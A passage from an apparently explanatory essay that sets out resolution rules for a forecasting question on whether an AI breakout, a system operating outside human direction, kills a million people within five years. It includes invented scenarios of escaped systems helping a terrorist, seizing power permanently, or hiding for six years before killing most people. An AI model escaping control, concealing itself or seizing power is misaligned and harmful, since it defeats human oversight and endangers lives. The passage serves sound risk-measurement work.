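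2. **First.** The breakout with the earliest starting date counts, even if people discover it later. Copies of the system, and any other systems that it creates or recruits, are part of the same breakout.
3. **Window.** The five years start on the day the system begins to operate outside human direction.
4. **Deaths.** The toll includes all excess deaths, anywhere in the world, that would not have happened without the breakout. Deaths from failed services, war and deliberate shutdowns count. If the breakout only made a disaster more likely, the toll includes a share of the deaths equal to the rise in probability divided by the new probability.
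5. **Exclusions.** Deaths caused by AI systems that remain under human control do not count. Lives that AI saves do not reduce the toll, and financial losses are irrelevant.
6. **Judges.** Before the question opens, its organisers appoint seven judges, including demographers, epidemiologists and computer security specialists, and a substitute for each. The judges decide whether and when a breakout began. Within two years of the end of the window, they publish an estimate of the toll and the probability that it reached one million.
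7. **Result.** The question settles at that probability. If no breakout begins before 2040, the organisers cancel the question and score nobody. If so many people die that no judges can meet, the answer is yes, and forecasters should answer as if somebody would still score them.

The 30-day rule separates a breakout from an incident that people can stop once they notice it. OpenAI stopped the July agents' runs after its security alert, so that episode would not qualify. But the rule also excludes a system that kills two million people in a week before its operators switch it off, so that disaster would need a separate question.

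A five-year window would have included Russia's economic collapse, which passed a million excess deaths in its fourth year. A 20-year window would also include slower disasters, but the judges would find it much harder to estimate how many people would have died anyway.

The rule on deaths is broader than Anthropic's 2023 definition, which required that a model "directly caused" the harm. Kasirzadeh objects that this overlooks indirect causes, such as an AI arms race that leads to war. She also points out that several models, each below the danger threshold, could together cause a catastrophe, which is why the second rule groups systems that co-operate. California's phrase "materially contribute" also allows for indirect causes, but it gives no way to decide how much of a war's toll to count.

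The next table applies the rules to some invented events.

| Event | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A government cuts the power to stop an escaped system, and 1.5 million people die | Yes | Deaths from deliberate shutdowns count |
| A breakout raises the chance of a war from 10% to 40%, and the war kills 1.2 million people | Probably no | Three quarters of the deaths count, or 900,000 |
| An escaped system helps a terrorist make a virus that kills five million people | Yes | The terrorist would have failed without the breakout |
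| A model still under its developer's control gives the same help | Not scored | No breakout happened |
| An escaped system takes power permanently and kills 2,000 people | No | The toll is too low |
| An escaped system hides for six years, then kills most of humanity | No | The deaths fall outside the window |

The last two results are troubling because they count some of the outcomes people fear most as a "no". A separate question about who holds power would cover the takeover. The hidden system is harder to cover, because it could stay hidden past the end of any window short enough to give an answer within a few years. Organisers could ask forecasters for a second estimate with no closing date, but nobody could ever score a "no" on it.
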